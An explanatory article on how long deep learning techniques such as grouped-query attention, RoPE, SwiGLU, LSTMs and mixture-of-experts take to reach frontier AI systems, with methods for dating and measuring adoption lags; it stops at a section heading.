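# How long deep learning techniques take to get from publication into frontier AI systems

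## From a published technique to a frontier system: the steps and the terms

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which large neural networks learn tasks from examples. Researchers keep publishing new techniques for arranging these networks, training them, or running them more efficiently. Some of these techniques reach frontier systems, which are models among the most capable or most expensive to train at the time of their release. A technique's adoption lag is the time from its first publication to a stated kind of use in frontier systems, such as its first appearance in any of them.

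Some techniques reach a released system within months, while others take more than a decade. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it writes. The paper came out in May 2023, and about two months later Meta released Llama 2, whose largest version used the technique (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Meta trained the Llama 2 models between January and July of that year, so the project was already under way when the paper appeared. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a design for handling sequences such as speech, took far longer. They date from 1997 (*Long Short-Term Memory dramatically improves Google Voice etc*, 2015), and some eighteen years later *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) announced that Google's phone app was using them for voice searches.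 *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) puts a first launch on Android in 2012, which would make the lag fifteen years.

### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a network for images, where the early layers might pick out edges and the deeper ones faces. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

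Nobody sets these by hand. During training, a program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight w moves a small distance the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The optimizer is the exact rule for turning gradients into steps, and many optimizers use a more sophisticated rule than this formula. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 4 million, or about 500,000 steps. The steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced.

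Most leading models today are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. An LSTM works through a sequence one position at a time. The transformer replaces that recurrence with attention, so computers can process the positions of a training text in parallel. In an attention layer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. A layer does this several times in parallel, in what researchers call heads. While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, which takes up a lot of space for long texts. Grouped-query attention reduces the memory needed by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values.

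Developers train language models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months for leading models, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second, post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on good example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. For the chat version of Llama 2, Meta gathered more than a million human judgements between pairs of answers, in fourteen weekly batches.

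The usual measure of how much calculation a training run takes is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use a standard approximation for training compute:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to compute the output and four more to compute the gradients. For the largest Llama 2 model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta reports that training this model took 1.72 million chip-hours, which would be about 36 days on 2,000 chips running continuously.

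Compute can also measure how good a technique is. If a network with the new technique reaches the same performance on half the compute, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of two. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. A technique's gain can change with the amount of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, discusses one comparison in its newsletter in which a modern transformer had a 6.3-fold gain over an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶. A small experiment can therefore overstate or understate the gain a technique would give in a large model.

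### Four steps after publication

Suppose a university group publishes a modified attention layer. In experiments on models with one billion parameters, it reaches the usual loss with 20 percent less compute. Getting it into a frontier system takes four more steps.

The adoption lag starts at publication, so it leaves out invention, which includes having the idea, discarding the versions that failed and writing the paper. Publication can be a somewhat arbitrary starting point. Ainslie and colleagues note that another programmer, Markus Rabe, had independently developed grouped-query attention and put an implementation online. The technique also generalises one from 2019 in which all attention heads share a single set of keys and values. Still, invention and adoption involve different work, and a field could become much quicker at one without any change in the other.

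Diffusion time is the time until the people who could use a technique know of it and take it seriously. For researchers at the large labs, this takes reading time and judgement. Besides papers, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention rumours and the study of rivals' models as channels, and observe that just learning that something is possible helps a competitor to focus. In the imaginary case, somebody at the lab may read about the new attention layer within days. Taking it seriously can take much longer, since dozens of other papers promise similar savings and no team can try them all. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains and hosts openly available models, warns readers against testing every new architectural variant. If the inventors work at the lab, this step can take almost no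 time.

Next, the team has to test whether the layer helps in its own setting and at full scale. Verification time is the time this testing takes. The main tool is the ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what it contributes. Ablations need research staff to design and interpret them, but the main resource they use is chips. The playbook's rule for changes to a working design is: "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as speed or stability, without reducing performance too much. Hugging Face warns against trusting intuition here, because scientific papers look like excellent training text, yet adding them can make small models worse.

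Published results are rarely enough for an organisation deciding whether to adopt a technique. Ainslie and colleagues had tested grouped-query attention only on encoder-decoder models, an older kind of transformer with separate parts for processing input and generating output. They had converted existing models, and they lacked the compute to compare their largest one with a model trained from scratch. So Meta ran its own ablations. It trained three 30-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each, identical except for the type of attention and a compensating change elsewhere. By the formula above, each took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, some 3 percent of what the largest Llama 2 model needed. Grouped-query attention did about as well as ordinary attention on most tests. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a post about a later and much smaller model, describes a similar result from another test of the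 technique, with 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Organisations repeat part of the work because their data, model sizes and goals differ.

The difficult part of the definition is "at full scale." Epoch AI cites a remark by Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A lab cannot do a full frontier-sized training run for each candidate, so it tests at a few smaller sizes and extrapolates. These tests probably account for much of the labs' compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly different periods. The rest includes ablations, but also generating artificial training data and training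 models that are never released.

Integration time is the engineering time spent making a technique work with existing code, chips, training methods and serving software (the programs that run the finished model for its users). The core of Megatron-LM, an established program for large training runs, has about 93,000 lines of code. A new attention layer has to work with every part that involves attention, including the code that divides a model among thousands of chips. Errors in that code can be hard to notice. Hugging Face reported a subtle bug in its own code of this kind, and it restarted one training run after a trillion tokens.

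Hardware can determine which of two techniques developers choose when both perform about equally well. Meta serves its largest Llama 2 models on eight chips and gives each chip some of the attention heads. The 2019 technique has a single shared set of keys and values, which can't be divided among the chips by head. Either all eight chips hold a copy, which loses the memory saving, or the engineers split the work in another way that complicates the service. Grouped-query attention with eight sets gives each chip one. Touvron and colleagues cite both the ablation results and ease of scaling as reasons for their choice, so verification and integration happened together in this case.

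The last stage is waiting time, during which a tested and integrated technique waits for a training run to start, finish and lead to a release. Hardly anyone is still working on the technique itself. The run needs a free cluster of chips, a decision to begin, and calendar time. Large runs have a design freeze, a date after which the team no longer changes the design. Suppose that pretraining takes three months and that post-training and safety testing take another three. If the imaginary attention layer is ready a week before the freeze, it reaches users about six months later, but if it is ready a week after and the next run starts six months after the first, it takes about twelve months.

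A model's release can be delayed even after training is finished. Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 with grouped-query attention, then delayed its release because the team had not had enough time for red teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. Some techniques, however, can be adopted without waiting for the next big pretraining run. Ainslie and colleagues showed how to convert a finished model to grouped-query attention with about 5 percent of its original pretraining compute. Techniques that only affect post-training do not have to wait for pretraining either.

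The four durations add up to the adoption lag only if each step starts when the previous one ends, and the steps often overlap. Engineers may write the fast version of a layer while the ablations are still running, and they may have to change the design after a test at a larger size. Outsiders usually know only when the paper appeared and when the model came out, so they have to infer how long each step took.

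### Serial costs

More effort can shorten some of this time, but not all of it. A serial cost is a delay that must pass before the next dependent step can begin, no matter how many researchers are working. The clearest example is the pretraining run. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, and a hundred more people would not make the gradient steps finish sooner. More or faster chips can shorten the run, up to a point, but the steps still have to happen in order.

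Verification is serial when each test depends on the result of the one before it. Suppose a lab has ten candidate changes, and each takes a two-week training run to test. If the changes don't affect one another and the lab has enough chips, it can test all ten at once, in two weeks. But components of a network often interact, so the playbook recommends testing one change, adding it to the baseline if it helps, and testing the next change against the new baseline. Done strictly, this takes twenty weeks. The amount of compute and the number of people are the same in both cases, so the extra eighteen weeks come entirely from the dependence between the tests.

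Frontier systems can improve quickly even when techniques take a long time to reach them. If every useful technique arrived one year after publication, those systems would improve as fast as the published techniques did, but a year later. The lag slows the rate of improvement when researchers need the result of one step before they can take the next, for example when nobody can tell which attention design to refine until a full-sized model has used the current one.

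The time from publication to adoption matters for forecasts of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI systems that speed up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. Epoch AI describes a loop that some people expect, in which automated researchers find better techniques, which in turn make better automated researchers. Its main doubt concerns compute, since many past gains seem to have come from using a few techniques at ever larger scale. Calendar time could be a separate limit, even for a lab with chips to spare. If adoption takes a year, the time that faster AI researchers could save depends on what fills the year. Researchers who think a hundred times faster could remove most of a year spent mostly on reading, judging and writing code, but far less of a year spent on training runs that each depend on the one before.

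## Choosing the dates and calculating a lag

A statement such as "adoption takes a year" is ambiguous without the two dates used to calculate it. For example, rotary position embedding (RoPE) is part of most openly documented language models today. Its lag is two months, one year or two years depending on the dates chosen, and one careless choice gives a negative lag of twelve months.

### The procedure

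The first step is to define the technique narrowly enough that someone could check whether a given model uses it. The most useful start date is the day an outsider could first have learned enough to build the technique. In machine learning this is usually the date of the preprint, the version of a paper that researchers post online before peer review. Conference and journal versions can appear much later. The preprint of GPipe, a method for dividing a model among many chips, came out in November 2018 and the conference paper in December 2019. Occasionally a blog post or working code comes before the preprint, and then the start date should be the earlier one.

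The end date depends on the question. First adoption is the date of the first frontier system known to use the technique, and it shows how quickly a technique can reach a frontier system when an organisation is eager to use it. Outside adoption is the date of the first such system built outside the inventors' own organisation, so it includes the time other people needed to hear about the technique and trust it. Majority adoption is the date from which more than half of new frontier systems use the technique. This is closest to what people mean when they call a technique standard, but it is the hardest date to establish because it requires a list of each period's frontier systems and a record of the techniques they use.

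The subtraction is calendar arithmetic, in months:

lag = 12 × (end year − start year) + (end month − start month)

The lag from February 2020 to April 2022 is 12 × 2 + 2 = 26 months. Ignoring the days can make this wrong by up to a month, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Three worked examples

RoPE gives a transformer information about word order, which attention by itself ignores. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query at position m and a key at position n then depends on how far apart the tokens are, because their angles differ by (m − n)θ.

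SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. The older kind multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function and multiplies by a second matrix. Noam Shazeer of Google introduced SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It adds a third matrix and lets one product act as a gate on another:

output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

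Here x is the input, W, V and W₂ are the matrices, and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Swish(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. The third example is grouped-query attention, the memory-saving technique that Meta used in Llama 2.

| Technique | Start (preprint) | First adoption | Outside adoption | Majority adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022: 12 months | PaLM: 12 months | February 2023: 22 months |
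| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022: 26 months | LLaMA, February 2023: 36 months | February 2023: 36 months |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023: 2 months | Llama 2: 2 months | 2 or 14 months |

PaLM was a 540-billion-parameter Google model, and LLaMA was the first of Meta's Llama series. PaLM counts as outside adoption of RoPE, which came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi, but not of SwiGLU, which came from Google.

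The majority dates come from counting entries in a public table of 53 well-known language models released between June 2017 and December 2025. Of the table's five models from 2022, two used RoPE and one used SwiGLU. From LLaMA onwards, all 38 models use RoPE in at least some layers, and 32 use SwiGLU. The two techniques were published fourteen months apart but became standard in the same month, apparently because LLaMA, an influential open-weight model, contained both. SwiGLU's lag is 36 months and RoPE's is 22 entirely because SwiGLU was published earlier, so the difference is not evidence that SwiGLU was harder to test or build.

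The counts for grouped-query attention are too small to give a firm lag. Three of the four models from the second half of 2023 used it, then four of eight in the next half-year, then seven of ten. The lag is 2 months if the first majority is enough, but 14 months if the majority has to last. If one early 2024 entry were corrected to show that the model used it, both rules would give 2 months. The blogger lambpetros, in *What Actually Works*, estimates that grouped-query attention took roughly 12 months to spread, FlashAttention 24 and mixture-of-experts 36.

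### How the answer changes with the definition

RoPE has at least three possible start dates. Jianlin Su developed the method in a series of blog posts early in 2021, according to EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) dates it to 3 February of that year. The preprint, *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), followed on 20 April, and the journal version came out in February 2024. The lag to LLaMA is 24 months from the blog posts, 22 from the preprint and minus 12 from the journal version.

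The blog posts are probably the right starting point for measuring the lag among people who read them. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published its own explanation of RoPE on the day of the preprint. RoPE had already attracted wide interest among some Chinese language researchers, and EleutherAI wanted to bring it to everyone else. The group had also tested the method in many settings and found that it matched or beat the alternatives. So at least one outside group had learned about RoPE and done much of its testing before the preprint date, which is the usual starting point.

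EleutherAI then used RoPE in GPT-J, which came out within about two months of the preprint. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, released the year before, so it was not a frontier system and isn't in the table. If any language model counted, though, the lag would be two months instead of twelve. The end date could also include uses outside language models. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) had applied RoPE to speech recognition by July 2021. People who say that good ideas spread through machine learning in weeks often mean this kind of use, and they may be right about it, but it doesn't show how soon a lab will risk an expensive training run on an idea.

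For SwiGLU, the lag depends more on what counts as the technique. Shazeer's paper proposed several gated layers that differ only in the function applied to the gate. Google used one of these, GEGLU, in its T5 v1.1 model by October 2020, after 8 months, and a similar layer in LaMDA, a large dialogue model it announced in May 2021. If the technique is "a gated feed-forward layer in a transformer", Google adopted it in about a year and spent the next year choosing between close variants. Counting from the original gated linear unit, which dates from 2016, the lag to PaLM would be more than five years. Twenty-six months is correct for SwiGLU itself, but it's a poor estimate of how long Google took to adopt gating.

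The two-month lag for grouped-query attention is suspiciously short. The preprint appeared on 22 May 2023 and Llama 2 on 18 July, 57 days later. If pretraining the largest model took the 36 days estimated earlier, Meta had three weeks left to read the paper, run its ablations, write the code, tune the model for chat and check its safety. Meta more likely chose the design before the paper was public. This wouldn't have required a leak, because at least one other programmer had the same idea independently. In that case, the lag from publication to decision was zero or negative, and the 57 days mostly measure how long Meta took to finish the model.

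Anyone quoting a lag should therefore give both dates and say what happened on each.

### Four datasets and what they cover

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He wanted to know how much compute researchers had used to develop them, but his dates can also be used to calculate how old the innovations were when each model was released. His table lists 24 in Llama 3 and 17 in DeepSeek-V3, with five in both. Their median age was about 41 months at Llama 3's release, taken as 23 July 2024, and about 28 months at DeepSeek-V3's release, taken as 27 December 2024.

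These ages describe what a frontier model consists of, which is mostly techniques that have been public for years, plus a few new ones. The oldest entry, a method for programming graphics chips that DeepSeek used, dates from 2014, three years before the transformer was introduced. The ages don't measure adoption lag, because a technique's age rises with each new model that uses it. SwiGLU was 53 months old when Llama 3 came out, but PaLM had used it at 26 months and LLaMA at 36.

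The gap between the two models is also weaker evidence of a difference in speed than it seems, because five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 innovations came from DeepSeek itself and were all less than a year old. Without them, the median age rises from 28 months to about 39, close to the figure for Llama 3. Barnett warns that developers cite their own organisation's work more readily, so the catalogue probably overstates the share of in-house techniques. The catalogue is also incomplete. It lists both RMSNorm, a simplified way of normalising a layer's numbers, and SwiGLU under Llama 3 alone. But DeepSeek-V3 also uses RMSNorm, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V2, the model on which DeepSeek-V3 builds, among SwiGLU's users.

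Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, started with a list of innovations from a survey of large language models and checked which of them appeared in the ten publicly documented models with the most training compute before June 2023. Twenty-six innovations had some link to industry and at least one adopter. Google's 14 accounted for 55 adoptions, OpenAI's five for 19 and Meta's three for 13, so an average innovation from these companies was in about four of the ten models. Even techniques that had been adopted at least once, then, did not normally reach a majority of the models. This is partly because some techniques serve the same purpose. For example, the list contains four ways of encoding position, including RoPE, and a model generally needs only one.

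Cottier and colleagues counted adoptions and did not calculate lags, but their method shows how much judgement goes into choosing the dates. They used the earliest publication they could find in the citations of the survey or of the ten models as the origin. For weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small, the citations led back to statistics work from 1943, and they dropped the technique. They describe their choices of innovations, origins and models as "somewhat arbitrary."

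The 53-model table covers the longest period and records the same few design choices for every model, which makes it the easiest source for majority dates. But the selection is limited to widely discussed models with public documentation, and many of them, such as Mistral 7B, were far from the largest of their time. Most models also have only one row, although their small and large versions can differ. The Llama 2 row, for example, lists grouped-query attention, which Meta used only in the bigger versions.

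The best record for 2026 is Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of diagrams and fact sheets with entries up to 23 November. About two thirds of its 93 models from that year use grouped-query attention in at least some layers, but only nine of the 28 models with 500 billion parameters or more do. Most of the other large models use multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing keys and values instead. Whether grouped-query attention is the majority choice in 2026 therefore depends on whether a model with 4 billion parameters counts as much as one with a trillion. The definition of majority adoption refers to frontier systems, so the group of 28 is more relevant, though it includes several reworked versions of the same model.

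RoPE is also less dominant than it was. Many models in the gallery now apply it only in layers whose attention is limited to nearby text, and the 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026 replaces it with a learned alternative. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, still call it a core component of modern transformers.

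### Errors that make lags look shorter or longer

All these records were made by taking existing models and tracing the techniques in them. Techniques that nobody adopted are missing, so the records can't be used to estimate the chance that a new technique will be adopted. This survivorship bias also distorts trends. When DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024, any technique in it from 2024 was less than a year old, and any from 2019 was at least about five years old. A plot of age against year of publication therefore slopes steeply down even if adoption isn't speeding up, because slower techniques from 2024 haven't had time to arrive.

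The remedy is to list techniques when they are published, before anyone knows which will succeed, and to keep those not yet adopted. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the lag is known only to be longer than the time observed so far. One example is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a design that attracted great interest in early 2024. lambpetros found no public evidence of its large-scale use by the end of 2025, so its lag belongs in the data as "more than a year and a half."

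A survival curve uses this partial information. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share of techniques that have not yet been adopted t months after publication:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all adoption times tᵢ up to t

dᵢ is the number of techniques adopted at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number not yet adopted and still under observation just before tᵢ. As an example, we can combine the three first-adoption lags above (2, 12 and 26 months) with three imaginary techniques that were published 8, 20 and 40 months ago and that no frontier system has used.

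| Months since publication | Still waiting and observed | Adopted | Share not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 26 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The technique published 8 months ago counts among the six at month 2 but drops out before month 12, because nobody knows yet whether labs will have adopted it by then. The median lag for the three adopted techniques alone is 12 months, but the curve doesn't fall below one half until month 26. Six techniques are far too few for a real estimate, but ignoring those not yet adopted always makes the lag look shorter. The method assumes that techniques observed for only a short time would have fared like the others. Labs will never use most published ideas, so a realistic curve would level off well above zero, possibly above one half. If it levels off above one half, there is no median lag, and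 one has to report the share of techniques that labs ever adopt separately from the time the adopted ones took.

Secrecy has the opposite effect on first adoption, because it can make a technique's first use appear later than it was. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about them, and Barnett covered no proprietary models. If OpenAI trained a model with SwiGLU in 2021 and did not disclose it, outsiders could not record it. For a given start date, a first-adoption lag calculated from public records is therefore an upper limit. Even openly published papers can leave out techniques that were used. Google reported that it had restarted PaLM's training from earlier saved copies to get past sudden jumps in the loss. Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other teams did the same without reporting it, and excluded the technique. If apparent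 first adoptions cluster in openly documented models and none appear in closed ones, that is a sign that earlier uses are missing from the record.

Measuring to the release date also overstates the lag, because a team chooses a model's design well before releasing it. This error is easiest to see when the measured lag is shorter than the time needed to train and test the model, as with Llama 2.

A lab can use a technique before publishing it. Two entries in Barnett's catalogue have the same date as the model that used them: Meta's scaling laws, which are formulas for dividing compute between model size and data, and DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. The calculated lag is zero, but the developers had to use both techniques before or during training, so the lag from publication to first use is negative by at least a large part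 of a training run. Such cases appear in a dataset as a cluster of lags at or near zero, nearly all for techniques developed in-house.

Labs distort the measured lag further when they deliberately delay publication. Suppose a lab uses a new attention layer in a closed model in January and publishes the paper the following January, and a rival releases a model with the layer six months after that. The lag measured from publication is six months, but the rival's model came out eighteen months after the first lab used the layer. If labs began to hold papers back for longer, measured lags could shrink even if no one adopted techniques any faster.

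## LSTMs and mixture-of-experts: two techniques that waited years

LSTMs and mixture-of-experts have two of the longest adoption lags in deep learning. LSTMs were published in 1997, and Google announced their use in voice search about 18 years later. Mixture-of-experts, a way of running only part of a network for each token, dates from 1991. Companies began to document it in their flagship models in 2024, about 33 years later. The lag is about seven years if counted from 2017, when researchers at Google gave the technique its modern form.

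### How an LSTM carries information forward

A simple recurrent network reads a sequence one position at a time. At step t it combines the new input xₜ with its own previous output hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

W and U are matrices of weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. To learn that a word at step 1 matters at step 100, the training program has to pass the gradient back through 99 steps, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is typically 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the gradient is left. If it is 1.1, the gradient grows more than 12,000-fold. Researchers call this vanishing and exploding gradients. A program can cap a gradient that is too large, but one that has vanished contains almost no information about the distant past. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his diploma thesis in 1991.

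Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published their solution, the LSTM, in November 1997. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell state cₜ, which changes from step to step mainly by addition. The standard version today has three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = fₜ ⊗ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊗ gₜ

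hₜ = oₜ ⊗ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the state passes to the rest of the network. Along the cell state, each step multiplies the gradient by fₜ alone. With a forget gate of 0.99, 37 percent of the gradient remains after 99 steps.

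The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1. The gradient survives in full, but the cell cannot clear old contents, so on a long continuous stream its state can grow until it is useless. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate, which later users relied on, in 1999 and published the journal version in 2000.

### From handwriting to Google Translate

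In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a method that let them train an LSTM on a recording and its transcript without anyone marking when each sound occurred. Graves's LSTM systems won several handwriting recognition contests in 2009. In 2013 a deep LSTM by Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton set a record on TIMIT, a standard speech benchmark, with an error rate of 17.7 percent in recognizing speech sounds. Google's speech team published results on large-scale voice search data in 2014 and made its announcement about the phone app in September 2015.

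Beaufays gives an earlier launch date of 2012, which is hard to reconcile with this record. In 2014 Google's team described its work as the first distributed training of LSTMs on a large cluster, and 2012 is when ordinary deep networks, without recurrence, entered Google's speech recognition. The later date is probably safer. Google Translate followed in September 2016 with a system that used eight LSTM layers to read a sentence and eight to write its translation. In human ratings on several language pairs, it made about 60 percent fewer errors than the older phrase-based system. The LSTM was then almost 19 years old, and the transformer, which soon replaced it, was published nine months later.

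The design of the LSTM cell changed little over this period. In 2015 Klaus Greff and colleagues compared eight LSTM variants in about 5,400 training runs and found none that clearly beat the standard one, which was by then ten years old. They also found that the forget gate was one of the cell's most important parts. Most of the delay after 2000 therefore came from factors other than the cell's design.

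Some uses of LSTMs required far more computing power than was available in 1997. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best LSTM language model published up to then took 59 hours to train on 32 graphics chips, each doing about 1.09 trillion operations a second. The total was 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A 1997 workstation doing 100 million operations a second would have needed more than 2,000 years to do the same training, and the fastest supercomputer of that year, at roughly a trillion a second, would have needed almost three months.

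Data had also grown, but by a much smaller factor. TIMIT contains about five hours of speech, while Google's team trained on about 1,900 hours in 2014. Software was a smaller obstacle, but it still took work. When Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le built an LSTM translator at Google in 2014, their own code processed about 1,700 words a second on one graphics chip. That was too slow, so they had to divide the network among eight chips, and training still took about ten days.

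It is harder to establish whether researchers also doubted LSTMs. The handwriting contests are the best evidence that they did, because LSTMs were winning in 2009 with modest data and hardware, yet large companies took several more years to use them. But handwriting was a minor product, so the companies may have had little to gain. In speech recognition, ordinary neural networks took even longer than LSTMs to be adopted, and both entered Google's products within about three years of each other. This suggests a cause common to all neural networks, which could be either scepticism or a lack of computing power. The two are hard to separate, because the results that changed people's minds around 2012 depended on graphics chips. For translation and large-scale speech recognition, a lack of computing power and data is enough to explain most of the delay, and disbelief probably accounts for a few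 years at the end.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that every token passes through all its weights. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, take the place of the single one in a layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small set of extra weights, the router, produces a score for every expert. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

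y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its share in the sum. In the 2017 version, the shares come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two get shares of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. The layer skips the other two, whose weights still take up memory but need no arithmetic for this token.

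A model of this kind has two sizes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The published dimensions account for nearly all of this. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, which makes 44 million parameters. A layer has 256 experts that the router can select and one shared expert that every token uses, and 58 of the 61 layers are of this kind:

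total in experts: 257 × 44.04 million × 58 ≈ 656 billion

active in experts: 9 × 44.04 million × 58 ≈ 23 billion

Each token uses nine experts, the eight that the layer picks and the shared one. The remaining 14 billion or so parameters, in the attention layers, the three dense layers and the vocabulary, process every token, so they count towards both the total and active parameter counts. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula C ≈ 6ND is the number of active parameters. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much.

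The router brings a problem that dense networks do not have. Early in training a few experts are slightly better than the rest by chance, so they receive more tokens, learn faster and receive still more. In the end most experts go unused, which researchers call routing collapse. Shazeer and colleagues countered it by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w × (standard deviation ÷ mean)²

Both statistics are calculated from the total share that each expert received over a batch, and w is a constant that the researchers tune by hand. If four experts receive totals of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 2 and the variance is 12, so the squared ratio is 3. If each receives 2, the squared ratio is 0. Later designs mostly kept a penalty like this, although it pulls the router away from the experts that would predict the text best.

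### From whole networks to sparse layers, 1991 to 2017

The original mixture-of-experts technique, from 1991, saved no computation. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the concept to a paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues. Each expert was an entire network, and the method resembled an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues stacked mixtures of experts as layers inside one network, but every expert still ran on every input, even if its share of the result was almost zero.

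In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues combined the two elements that matter today, experts as a layer and a router that switches most of them off. Others had proposed switching off parts of a network before, without large gains. Shazeer and colleagues gave several reasons for this. Graphics chips are fast at arithmetic but slow at branching, which means doing different things for different inputs. The links between chips are slow compared with the chips themselves. The extra loss terms can reduce quality. Earlier experiments had also used collections of at most 600,000 images, too few to train billions of parameters.

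The remaining cause was what the paper calls the shrinking batch problem. A chip is efficient when it loads a set of weights once and applies them to many examples. If a batch has b examples and each goes to k of n experts, each expert receives only about kb/n examples. With 1,024 examples, 4,096 experts and k = 4, each expert receives one example on average. The team solved this by pooling the batches from all the chips before sending examples to the experts, so with d chips each expert received about d times as many.

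The model with 4,096 experts had 24 percent lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, than a model with four experts and the same amount of computation per word. It also beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, using 6 percent as much computation in its main layers. The saving in chip-hours was smaller, about eightfold (240 instead of 1,888), partly because the count of operations leaves out the output layer and the chips did about a third fewer operations per second than with the ordinary LSTM. The largest version, with 137 billion parameters, performed worse than some smaller ones.

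### Seven years at Google

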